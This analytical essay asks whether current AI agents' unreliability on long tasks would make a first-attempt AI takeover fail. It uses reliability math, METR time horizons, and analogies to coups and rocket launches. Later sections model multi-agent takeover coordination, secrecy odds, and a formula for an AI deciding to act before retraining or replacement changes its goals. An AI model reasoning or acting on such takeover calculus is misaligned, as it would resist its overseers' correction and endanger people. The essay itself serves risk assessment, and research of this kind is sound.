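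Newer forecasts are somewhat better. In October 2026, Suvarna and colleagues asked models to estimate their chance of success from the task description alone. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, while two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41. But GLM-5.2 succeeded on 62% to 73% of tasks, so it had less room to overestimate than the models Kaddour and colleagues tested. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

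An agent's success can't be fully predicted in advance, because runs of the same task start out almost identical and then diverge by chance. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) shows this with two small models on simulated household tasks. After the first few steps, the models' confidence distinguished easy tasks from hard ones fairly well, with a score of about 0.83. But their confidence at the start of a run did not distinguish successful from failed runs of the same task, with scores of 0.53 and 0.40. A planner can therefore hope to identify a plan that is likely to succeed, but not to predict whether a particular run of it will.

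Better forecasts would still raise an agent's first-attempt success rate, because it could decline tasks it was likely to fail. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested this by offering models a series of nine programming contracts, each paying $1 for success and deducting $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that the model could complete half of them. A model with perfect foresight would accept only that half and never fail, while one that accepted everything would break even.

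All the models were overconfident, but their choices were roughly rational given their estimated chances of success. After several failures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half the contracts. Its profits rose mainly because it became more cautious, not because it got better at telling which contracts it could complete. GPT-4.1 barely changed and continued to make almost no profit.

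Barkan and colleagues point out that overconfidence currently limits some of the risks from misaligned AI, because an agent that overestimates its abilities may attempt something harmful, fail and be caught. They warn that this could change quickly as models improve. Models may already contain the information needed to better predict their own success. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compared several ways of predicting whether a run would succeed, using three models in three environments. In all nine combinations, the best predictions came from the models' internal activity rather than the probabilities of the words they produced.

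## How reliable must each step of a single-attempt plan be, and how near are current agents?

A plan with 1,000 critical steps has an even chance of working only if each step goes right about 99.93% of the time. Nobody has measured whether agents are this reliable. Extrapolating from METR's tests puts a current agent's chance of completing a plan that would take a person 1,000 hours between practically zero and about 10%. Risky human undertakings that can't be fully rehearsed, such as coups and the first launches of new rockets, succeed roughly half the time.

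### The required rates

If every critical step has the same chance of going right, a plan with n steps and an overall chance of success q needs a per-step success rate of

q^(1/n)

| Critical steps | For a 10% chance overall | For a 50% chance | For a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.4% | 93.3% | 98.95% |
| 100 | 97.7% | 99.31% | 99.89% |
| 1,000 | 99.77% | 99.93% | 99.99% |

The rates in the bottom row differ only slightly, but they allow very different numbers of failures. To have a 10% chance of completing 1,000 steps, an agent can fail at about one step in 435. For a 50% chance, it can fail at about one in 1,440, and for a 90% chance, about one in 9,500. A failure here means a mistake that the agent doesn't repair.

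The steps of a real plan vary in difficulty, and probably nearly all are routine while a few are hard. If 990 steps each go right 99.99% of the time and another ten each go right 90% of the time, the plan has a 32% chance of success. Making the 990 routine steps perfect would raise this only to 35%. An agent's reliability on ordinary work is therefore a poor guide to its chances of completing such a plan, which depend almost entirely on the ten hard steps.

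### What changes the odds

A plan with fewer critical steps is easier to complete, but describing two steps as one doesn't help, because all the same things can still go wrong.

Backup methods can make up for an unreliable agent. If a step can be done by three independent methods, and each works 90% of the time, all three fail only once in 1,000 tries. But the agent has to notice when the first method fails, and the other two must still be possible after that failure. The methods also have to fail for different reasons. If a single cause blocks all of them 1% of the time, the step can't succeed more than 99% of the time, however many methods there are. A plan with 100 such steps would then have at most a 37% chance of success, compared with 90% if the three methods were fully independent.

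Recovering from mistakes during a run has a similar effect. By the recovery formula, an agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps must repair 77% of its mistakes to have a 10% chance of completing 1,000 steps, 93% for a 50% chance and 99% for a 90% chance. At the 52% repair rate that Duan and colleagues found, an agent could make a mistake on at most about one step in 700 and still have a 50% chance.

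When an opponent reacts to what an agent does, the agent's chance of success at each step depends on what happened earlier. Suppose an agent has a 99.93% chance of success at each of 1,000 steps when unopposed, and 99% once someone opposes it. Its overall chance is 50% without opposition, about 0.5% if opposition begins halfway through, and 31% if it begins with 50 steps left. An opponent can also block alternative routes or interfere with repairs. But opponents make mistakes too, such as misreading what they see or responding too slowly. Few tests of long tasks include anyone trying to stop the agent, so there is little evidence on how far its per-step success rate would drop.

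### Why task scores do not give per-step rates

A per-step success rate calculated from a benchmark score depends almost entirely on how many critical steps a task has, which testers rarely know. For example, GPT-6 Astra completed 62.5% of ShellBench's everyday requests, but that score alone doesn't give a per-step rate to compare with the table.

| Assumed critical steps per task | Implied per-step rate | Implied chance over 1,000 steps |
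|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | Practically zero |
| 50 | 99.06% | 0.008% |
| 500 | 99.91% | 39% |

Counting an agent's actions doesn't settle the matter, because many actions are unnecessary or easy to repeat.

Even with an exact count of steps, a per-step success rate calculated from an agent's average score could be misleading. The average can combine tasks that the agent always completes with tasks that it always fails, as METR found with GPT-5, and the calculated rate would not describe either group. When an agent always fails a task, at least one step is beyond it, and greater accuracy on the other steps would not change the result.

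The mistakes that fail a test also differ from those that would ruin a real plan. Many ShellBench runs failed because a note left out some of its sources, which would seldom ruin a plan. In other tests, mistakes that would ruin a plan go uncounted.

Rocket engineers have a related problem when they estimate a new rocket's reliability from the record of its parts. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) reports that new rockets fail on early flights significantly more often than such estimates predict. The estimates usually describe a mature rocket, whose makers have already found and fixed its worst faults. A new rocket still has errors in design, installation and quality control. Some of these affect several parts at once, and its makers miss them because they can do only limited testing of the whole rocket. Cross and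 Vesely, who worked for NASA, say a first flight can be ten times as likely to fail as a later flight of the same model. Per-step success rates from familiar, separate tasks could overestimate an agent's chances on a new plan for the same reason.

### A plan of 1,000 hours

We can measure a plan's length by how long it would take a skilled person, without counting its steps. Suppose a plan would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. That is 37 times the 50% horizon of 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported for the best public models.

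The next table applies the three curves for how success falls with task length. The logistic and Weibull curves use the slopes that fit Claude Opus 4.6. The last two columns show the 50% horizon an agent would need for a 10% or 90% chance of completing the plan.

| Curve | Chance of completing the plan | Horizon needed for a 10% chance | Horizon needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | About 1 in 140 billion | 300 hours | 6,600 hours |
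| Weibull | 1.7% | 86 hours | 47,000 hours |
| Logistic | 10% | 25 hours | 40,000 hours |

All of these figures are extrapolated, because no published test of agents comes near 1,000 hours. They vary enormously depending on which curve is used.

If the hazard rate is constant, current agents are far from reliable enough to complete such a plan. They have about a 2.5% chance of failing in each hour of human task time. That chance would need to fall to 0.23% for them to have a 10% chance of completing the plan, and to 0.07% for an even chance. If the logistic curve holds instead, they already have a 10% chance of completing it.

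All three curves give a 50% chance of completing a 1,000-hour task when the 50% horizon is 1,000 hours, because that is how the horizon is defined. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, agents would reach that length in about 19 months. A 90% chance would take between 2.5 and 3.25 years, depending on the curve. The constant hazard rate gives the shortest time, although it gives by far the lowest chance of success today. On the other two curves, success falls slowly as tasks get longer, but it also rises slowly as agents improve.

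Uncertainty about the horizon matters less than the choice between the logistic and constant-hazard models. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. A 50% horizon of 40 hours would raise the logistic estimate from 10% to 13%, and the constant-hazard estimate to about one in 34 million. If the interval around the 27-hour figure were proportionally as wide as the one Lee reported for Claude Opus 4.6, the logistic estimate would range from about 6% to 24%, and the constant-hazard estimate would stay below 1%.

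The estimate also assumes that the plan resembles METR's tasks, but agents do worse on ordinary work. A logistic curve through the two success rates that OpenAI reported in October for its own research tasks gives about a 2% chance of success at 1,000 hours, although this extrapolates even further beyond the data. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

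Agents also seldom lose marks on tests for mistakes they later correct. Suppose an agent makes an average of one mistake every 500 hours that it could correct in a test but that would end a real plan. It would have about a 14% chance of working for 1,000 hours without such a mistake, which would reduce the logistic estimate from 10% to 1.4%.

However, much of a long plan may not have to succeed on the first attempt. An agent could check and redo preparatory work, as it does when it writes software. If it could safely repeat all but 100 hours of the work, its chance of getting through those hours would be 8% with a constant hazard rate and 31% on the logistic curve. The lowest estimate would therefore rise from practically zero to 8%. But these estimates assume that checks reliably catch bad preparatory work, and agents are often poor judges of their own results.

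The same method badly underestimates people. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve to the results of METR's human testers, and it implies that they would have about a 0.05% chance of completing a 1,000-hour project. Yet people regularly finish projects that take six months. Unlike METR's testers, they can usually ask for help, divide the work and change a plan that isn't going well. An agent might be unable to do the same, but a very low extrapolated chance of success is weak evidence that it would fail.

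### Coups, first launches and missions to Mars

People's record in undertakings that are hard to repeat gives a more direct comparison. The coup figures below come from Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). The rocket figures come from The Space Review's count of the first orbital launch of each rocket family up to 2006, and from Cross and Vesely's count of early launches by experienced American makers. The Mars mission figures come from NASA.

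| Undertaking | Successes | What people could rehearse |
|---|---|---|
| Coup attempts, 1950–2010 | 227 of 457 (50%) | Ordinary military skills, but not how other units and officials would react |
| First launch of a rocket family, up to 2006 | 25 of 48 (52%), plus two partial successes | Engines and other parts on the ground |
| First or second launch of a new or modified rocket, 1980–2017 | 136 of 151 (90%) | Parts on the ground, and often in earlier flights |
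| Mars missions, 1960–1996 | 12 of 26 (46%), including partial successes | Parts on the ground and, for later missions, many of the same operations in earlier flights |

Powell and Thyne define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other members of the state elite to remove the country's leader. They count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The success rate was similar in most regions, from 46% in the Middle East to 56% in Asia, though only four of Europe's 12 attempts succeeded. Twelve of the 18 attempts between 2003 and 2010 succeeded.

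These plotters had big advantages over an outsider. They already held positions inside the state, and many could give orders to soldiers. They could also study earlier attempts, since the 94 countries in the data averaged almost five each. Powell and Thyne did not record how much anyone rehearsed, but the reaction of the rest of the armed forces was often decisive and could not be practised. They cite the 1962 attempt by Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, which failed because he could not win enough military support.

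The 50% rate also excludes plots that never became open attempts. In October 2000, for example, the Haitian government said it had foiled a coup plot and arrested eight senior police officers. Powell and Thyne left the case out because nobody had tried to take over. They dropped 167 events from earlier datasets for this reason, most of them plots and rumours. If all 167 were genuine plots that failed, the success rate would be 36%. The true effect could be smaller, because governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression, or larger, because many real plots never become public. Powell and Thyne still maintain the data, and said on their website in August 2026 that they would soon revise it substantially.

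People also choose when to attempt a coup. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* argues that plotters would not act without some assurance of success, because failure can mean prison, exile or death. The 50% rate therefore describes plans that looked promising to people who knew the situation well. Agents don't choose the tasks they are scored on, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. An agent that could tell good opportunities from bad ones would do better than its average.

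Rockets and Mars probes have no opponents, and their makers can test the parts thoroughly, but completely new rockets have still often failed. According to Seradata's *Maiden flights are becoming more reliable*, half of the new rockets introduced after 1990 failed on their first flight, though only three of the ten introduced after 2000 did. The Aerospace Corporation, an American research organisation, found that seven of 11 small rockets succeeded on their first flight.

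The 90% rate in the table is much higher, partly because it includes second flights and modified versions of existing rockets. It also includes only makers with at least five earlier successful launches. The difference suggests that experience with similar rockets helps a great deal, but it does not show exactly how much, because the studies cover different periods and types of rocket.

Cross and Vesely also estimated how quickly a rocket's risk of failure falls with successive successful flights. Their hypothetical new rocket has 17 elements that must all work, including five liquid-fuel engines, two solid-fuel motors and the systems that separate the stages. Its estimated chance of failing on the first flight is 13.4%, which means each element works about 99.2% of the time on average. The chance of failure falls to 7% after one successful flight and to 1.3% after ten, or about 99.92% reliability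 per element. That is almost the rate that each step of a 1,000-step plan needs for an even chance of success, but the rocket reaches it only after repeated flights. The comparison is loose, because an engine firing is not the same size of step as an agent's action.

A first launch can also serve as practice for later ones. Isar Aerospace's Spectrum rocket fell back to Earth in flames after about 30 seconds, and the company's chief executive called the launch "a great success", according to Slingshot's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure*. A company that can afford another rocket learns from a crash, so it may launch earlier and at higher risk than if it had only one chance.

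Each Mars probe had only one attempt, but the space agencies could learn from earlier missions. Astronomy's *Mars missions* (2016) reports that fewer than half of all 42 missions reached their objective and returned significant data, while all six in the 2000s lasted longer than expected. The agencies could improve only because they were able to continue after a failure, which is impossible for a project that ends with its first failure.

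Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, makes a common criticism of time horizons, that 50% success is a low bar and there are no data at 95% or 99%. This is a strong objection to using an agent unsupervised in ordinary work. Aviation regulators, for example, expect catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. But that is a standard for safe products, and people who are willing to gamble may accept much worse odds. Coup plotters have repeatedly gone ahead even though coups succeed only about half the time. A current agent's chance of completing a 1,000-hour plan is about a fifth of that on the logistic curve, and negligible with a constant hazard rate.

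## Does the shortfall show that an AI without practice could not take over?

Agents' failures on long tasks are good evidence that a current agent acting alone would fail if it attempted a takeover without practice. They are much weaker evidence about models a few years from now, or about a world where many AIs could each try. They also don't show that practice is necessary, because agents already succeed at some tasks they have never practised.

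To get from these failures to the conclusion that a takeover would fail, the argument needs five premises:

1. Agents often fail long, unfamiliar tasks on the first attempt.
2. A takeover would be harder than the tasks in the tests.
3. An AI could not make up for its lack of rehearsal in other ways.
4. One failed attempt would prevent any others.
5. The AI that makes the attempt will be about as unreliable as current agents.

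The test results directly support only the first of these five premises. The most favourable estimate of a current agent's chance of completing a 1,000-hour plan was 10%, so even if all five were true, a takeover would be unlikely but not impossible.

### Harder than the tests

A takeover would almost certainly be harder than a test task of the same length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper behind METR's time horizons, rated most of its tasks for "messiness" by counting how many of 16 features of real work each had, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or coordination in real time. The rated tasks had 3.2 of these features on average, and none had more than eight.

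Agents did worse on messier tasks than length alone would predict, by about eight percentage points for each additional messiness feature. At that rate, an agent's success rate on a task with eight features would be nearly 40 points lower than on an average task of the same length. A takeover would presumably have most of METR's 16 messiness features, more than any task METR studied.

Test tasks also lack opponents. Witkin's article in Transformer quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones. None of METR's tasks involves working with or against other autonomous agents, few require an agent to use a scarce resource efficiently, and few punish mistakes. METR thought coordination or competition would probably make tasks harder.

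How much harder a takeover would be depends partly on the people and systems that would resist it, and nobody has tested their reliability either. In a forum discussion of whether even a superintelligence could get such a plan right the first time, one user concluded that the harder a takeover is, the easier it should be to control AIs until safety research catches up.

### Learning from records

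People who replied to the LessWrong question mostly disputed the claim that an AI would have nothing to learn from. One user argued that the written record of past plans already contains or implies any plan a person could devise without groundbreaking experiments.

The questioner answered that a planning AI would need about as many examples as a language model gets during training, far more than recorded history contains. But this assumes that the AI would learn to plan from scratch, when a language model already knows a great deal about people and institutions. Human planners also manage with far fewer examples. Coup plotters, for example, succeeded about half the time with only a handful of earlier attempts in their own country to study. The questioner accepted that people learn from much less data, but took this as a sign that language models work fundamentally differently.

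A better answer to the reply is that records can mislead. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* gives the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 after studying the First World War. French commanders left gaps where they thought the terrain would slow an attacker. They expected a German advance through the Ardennes forest to take at least three days and probably a week, leaving time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the German army got through too quickly for that, and France fell. An AI that learned from human plans could be just as confidently wrong, especially since no AI carried out any of those plans.

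Knowing a good plan is also different from executing it. In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, the models had all the knowledge they needed and still made mistakes.

### Practising the parts

Another reply in the LessWrong discussion was that people will have given AIs a lot of real work long before any takeover attempt. Customers already pay for agents to form plans, test them and revise them, and each run can become training data.

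The amount of such work is growing quickly. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September. An agent doesn't automatically learn from this work, but developers can use the results to train the next model. Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures* argues, using a simplified scenario, that training on a wide variety of tasks would make an AI "a generally competent creative planner". Such an AI could make a particular plan without having seen examples of it.

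The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that people sometimes get complex technical projects right on the first try, as with the moon landing. They generally do this by first working in lower-stakes settings that are similar enough to teach them what they need. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how much NASA learned along the way. A fire during a launch rehearsal in January 1967 killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers understood every component well enough to identify the probable causes, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded.

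But practising the parts doesn't test how they work together. Suppose a plan has 20 parts, and practice has raised the agent's success rate on each to 99%. Its chance of completing all 20 is 82%. If each of the 19 transitions between parts is new to the agent and works 95% of the time, its chance of completing the whole plan falls to 31%.

The disagreement is therefore about how well practicing the parts of a task prepares an AI for the whole. Commenters on the *Irretrievability* essay reached the same point when arguing about whether people could align a superintelligent AI on the first try. Several said the question was quantitative and that historical analogies could not settle it. In a related discussion, an AI safety researcher gave a more hopeful analogy, that a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

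These views should apply to the AI as well as to its developers. Someone who expects safety methods to carry over from weak AIs to powerful ones has less reason to doubt that an AI's skills would carry over from ordinary work to a takeover. Those who think people can't align a superintelligence without a realistic trial have to explain why the AI wouldn't need a trial before taking over. Yudkowsky would probably answer that success depends on how well the planner understands the problem. He compares AI developers to alchemists, and he would expect a superintelligence to understand people much better than developers understand AI.

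### Adjusting along the way

An AI would not have to settle every detail of its plan in advance. One LessWrong user assumed that a capable AI would keep observing the results of its actions and adjust its next steps, as groups of people do. A user in the other forum discussion argued that requiring success on the first try is unrealistic unless somebody has already contained the AI so well that it gets only one chance. Otherwise, the user argued, it could run trials and would need far fewer of them than a person. The user noted that machine-learning systems already greatly reduce the number of experiments researchers need in drug development and materials science.

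This reply has some experimental support, because the best agents now learn the rules of ARC-AGI-3's games while playing them. But exploring in those games takes only a few extra moves. In a real plan, a trial could expose the AI if people noticed it, so the trial would itself be one of the critical steps.

The means of recovery can also fail. Yudkowsky's example is Viking 1, a NASA probe that worked on the surface of Mars for six years. Engineers could correct its faults by sending it new software. In November 1982, NASA sent an update to protect the ageing battery, and it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna at Earth. The probe could no longer receive corrections, and NASA never regained contact.

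### One AI or several

Carlsmith says that AIs have a "decisive strategic advantage" if they could kill or disempower all humans by trying. He distinguishes four ways this could happen. The last column of the table shows how reliable each agent would have to be, as inferred from his definitions.

| Who acts | What has to happen | Reliability required of each agent |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | It overcomes all opposition, including from other AIs | High throughout a long plan |
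| Several agents that coordinate | Enough of them succeed at their parts | Lower, if the plan can survive some failures |
| Many agents acting separately within a short period | People can't correct all the problems in time | Low, because no agent needs to complete a takeover plan |
| Many agents acting separately over a long period | People fail to correct the problems as they build up | Low, but people have more time to respond |

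The shortfall in first-attempt reliability is most reassuring about an agent acting alone. Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any single agent from ever becoming powerful enough to take over, and that this may be possible. But he generally counts copies of a model as one agent if they share the same goal for the world. One such agent could be thousands of copies that divide the work and check each other, although they would tend to make the same mistakes.

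Coordination can make a plan more or less likely to work. Suppose five agents each have a 70% chance of doing their part. A plan that needs all five succeeds 17% of the time, but a plan that needs only three of them succeeds 84% of the time. More agents also create more chances for discovery. If each has a 5% chance of giving the plan away, five agents have a 77% chance of keeping it secret, but 20 agents have only a 36% chance. The agents would also have to coordinate without having rehearsed together.

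Carlsmith considers this case harder to prevent than a takeover by one agent. As AIs become more capable, people will probably rely on some of them to keep others in check, and together those AIs could hold more power than anyone who opposed them. He adds that people might still be able to stop AIs from coordinating, for example by limiting how they communicate.

Tests of long tasks have little bearing on the last two cases. If many AIs seek power separately, no single AI has to complete 1,000 critical steps. The outcome depends on how many problems arise together and how quickly people correct them. If two AIs cause trouble six months apart, people have a chance to deal with the first before the second begins, but they might not if the gap is only days.

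### Many attempts

A plan with poor odds may still succeed if enough AIs try it. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 35 attempts succeeds is about 51%. Real attempts would not be fully independent, because copies of a model share its weaknesses and different models often make the same errors.

More importantly, a failed attempt may lead people to prevent the next one. Suppose each attempt succeeds with chance p, and each failure has a chance d of making people stop all further attempts. If there is always another AI ready to try, the chance that one of them eventually succeeds is

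p / (p + d − pd)

| Chance that each attempt succeeds | Failure ends further attempts 90% of the time | 50% of the time | 10% of the time | 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 18% | 53% | 92% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 9% |

When attempts rarely succeed, the total risk depends mainly on the ratio of p to d. An AI with a 1% chance of success per attempt poses a small total risk if people react strongly to the first failure, and a large one if they hardly react. Low reliability is therefore reassuring only if people respond to failures. The formula also keeps p constant, although later models would probably be more capable and could learn from public accounts of earlier failures.

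### Would a failure warn people?

There are good reasons to expect early attempts to fail visibly. One forum essay describes a toy simulation of 1,000 AIs that secretly plan a takeover. Each would need ten years to prepare, and their estimates of the time needed average ten years, with a standard deviation of two. The first attempt usually comes after about four years, because the AI that most underestimates the time needed acts first. With only ten AIs, it usually comes after about seven and a half years. These numbers are meant as illustrations, not predictions.

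*Preparing for a warning shot* similarly argues that a model that is excellent in some fields and weak in others may overestimate itself in an unfamiliar situation and fail in a way that people notice. Current agents do tend to be overconfident, but a more careful AI could allow for its overconfidence and wait until its chances were better.

*If Anyone Builds It* makes the best case against relying on such warnings. It argues that any AI that fails clumsily will be much weaker than a superintelligence, so people may learn the wrong lesson. For example, after a disaster caused by a person misusing AI, companies might argue that they need to build smarter models as a defence. The supplement also notes that the COVID-19 pandemic did not lead to a global ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak as the cause.

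*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists some conditions for an effective warning. People must notice the event, it must happen suddenly enough to stand out from a gradual worsening, and it must come while there is still time to act. An AI's failed takeover attempt might not meet all of them.

Some incidents change what AI companies do. OpenAI reports that the documented time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. Growth picked up after the company responded to a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This is one company's account of its own response, and it doesn't show that governments or competitors would stop further attempts. One alignment researcher predicted in a forum debate that people would see many failures of increasing size before any catastrophe. He granted that they might explain those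 failures away and so miss many chances to respond.

### Why an AI might act at poor odds

An AI might attempt a takeover even if it knew it would probably fail. *Can the AI afford to wait* argues that waiting is risky for an AI whose goals differ from its developers', because further training might change its goals or the developers might replace it. It may therefore prefer a poor chance of success now to a better chance that it might never get.

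Suppose that p₁ is the AI's chance of success now, p₂ is its chance if it waits, and s is the chance that it will still exist with the same goals when the time comes. If it cares only about succeeding, it should act now when

p₁ > s × p₂

An AI with a 5% chance of taking over now and a 50% chance in a year should wait unless its chance of surviving the year unchanged is below 10%. If waiting would raise its chance of taking over only to 10%, it should act now whenever its chance of surviving unchanged is below 50%.

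Commenters raised two good objections to this reasoning. One doubted that the first AI capable of a takeover would weigh its future so rationally, and expected some AIs to act too early and others to wait too long. Another pointed out that an AI too weak to be confident of taking over would have other ways to pursue its goals, such as compromising with people, and that we should not assume by default that it would gamble on world takeover.

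If AIs do act early, there will be more attempts, and most of them will fail. These failures would give people more warnings, but low reliability may not deter an AI from trying, and a failed attempt could still do serious harm.

### How long the shortfall might last

Current failure rates may soon be out of date. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January 2026 update, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing spending. METR's November estimate implies that horizons were still growing at about the same rate.

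Messiness may not slow this progress much. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, agents improved about as quickly on the messier tasks as on the others. But all the tasks, even the messier ones, were fairly clean compared with real work.

Marcus suspects that much of the recent progress came from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checks. These help most when a program can verify the work, so the same rate of growth may not apply to plans that a program cannot check. Even Naam, who thinks benchmarks exaggerate progress, notes that exponential growth quickly closes large gaps, since a hundredfold difference is about seven doublings.

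OpenAI's own research tasks give a more cautious estimate. If the 50% horizon on those tasks kept doubling roughly every five months, it would reach 1,000 hours in a little under four years, compared with about 19 months on METR's figures. Both calculations extrapolate a long way, and neither includes an opponent. But even the slower estimate is only a few years, so the unreliability of current agents doesn't show that their successors will be unreliable too.

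### Refuted or only weakened?

The no-practice objection combines a conclusion about takeover with a general claim about learning, that AI built with current methods becomes competent only at things for which it has a huge number of examples. One clear exception would refute the general claim. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 come close to being one, and fall short only because its training may have included many similar games.

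For the same reason, the rapid rise in scores on that test doesn't settle whether AI systems are learning from less and less data. The questioner said that evidence of this would change their mind.

Success on these new combinations of skills weakens the conclusion that an AI without practice could not take over, but does not refute it, because mistakes in the games have minor consequences and nobody is trying to stop the agent. An AI without practice is still more likely to discover a fatal mistake too late. If practice were strictly necessary, no future model built with current methods could take over without it. Since practice may only improve the odds, those odds have to be checked again for each new model.
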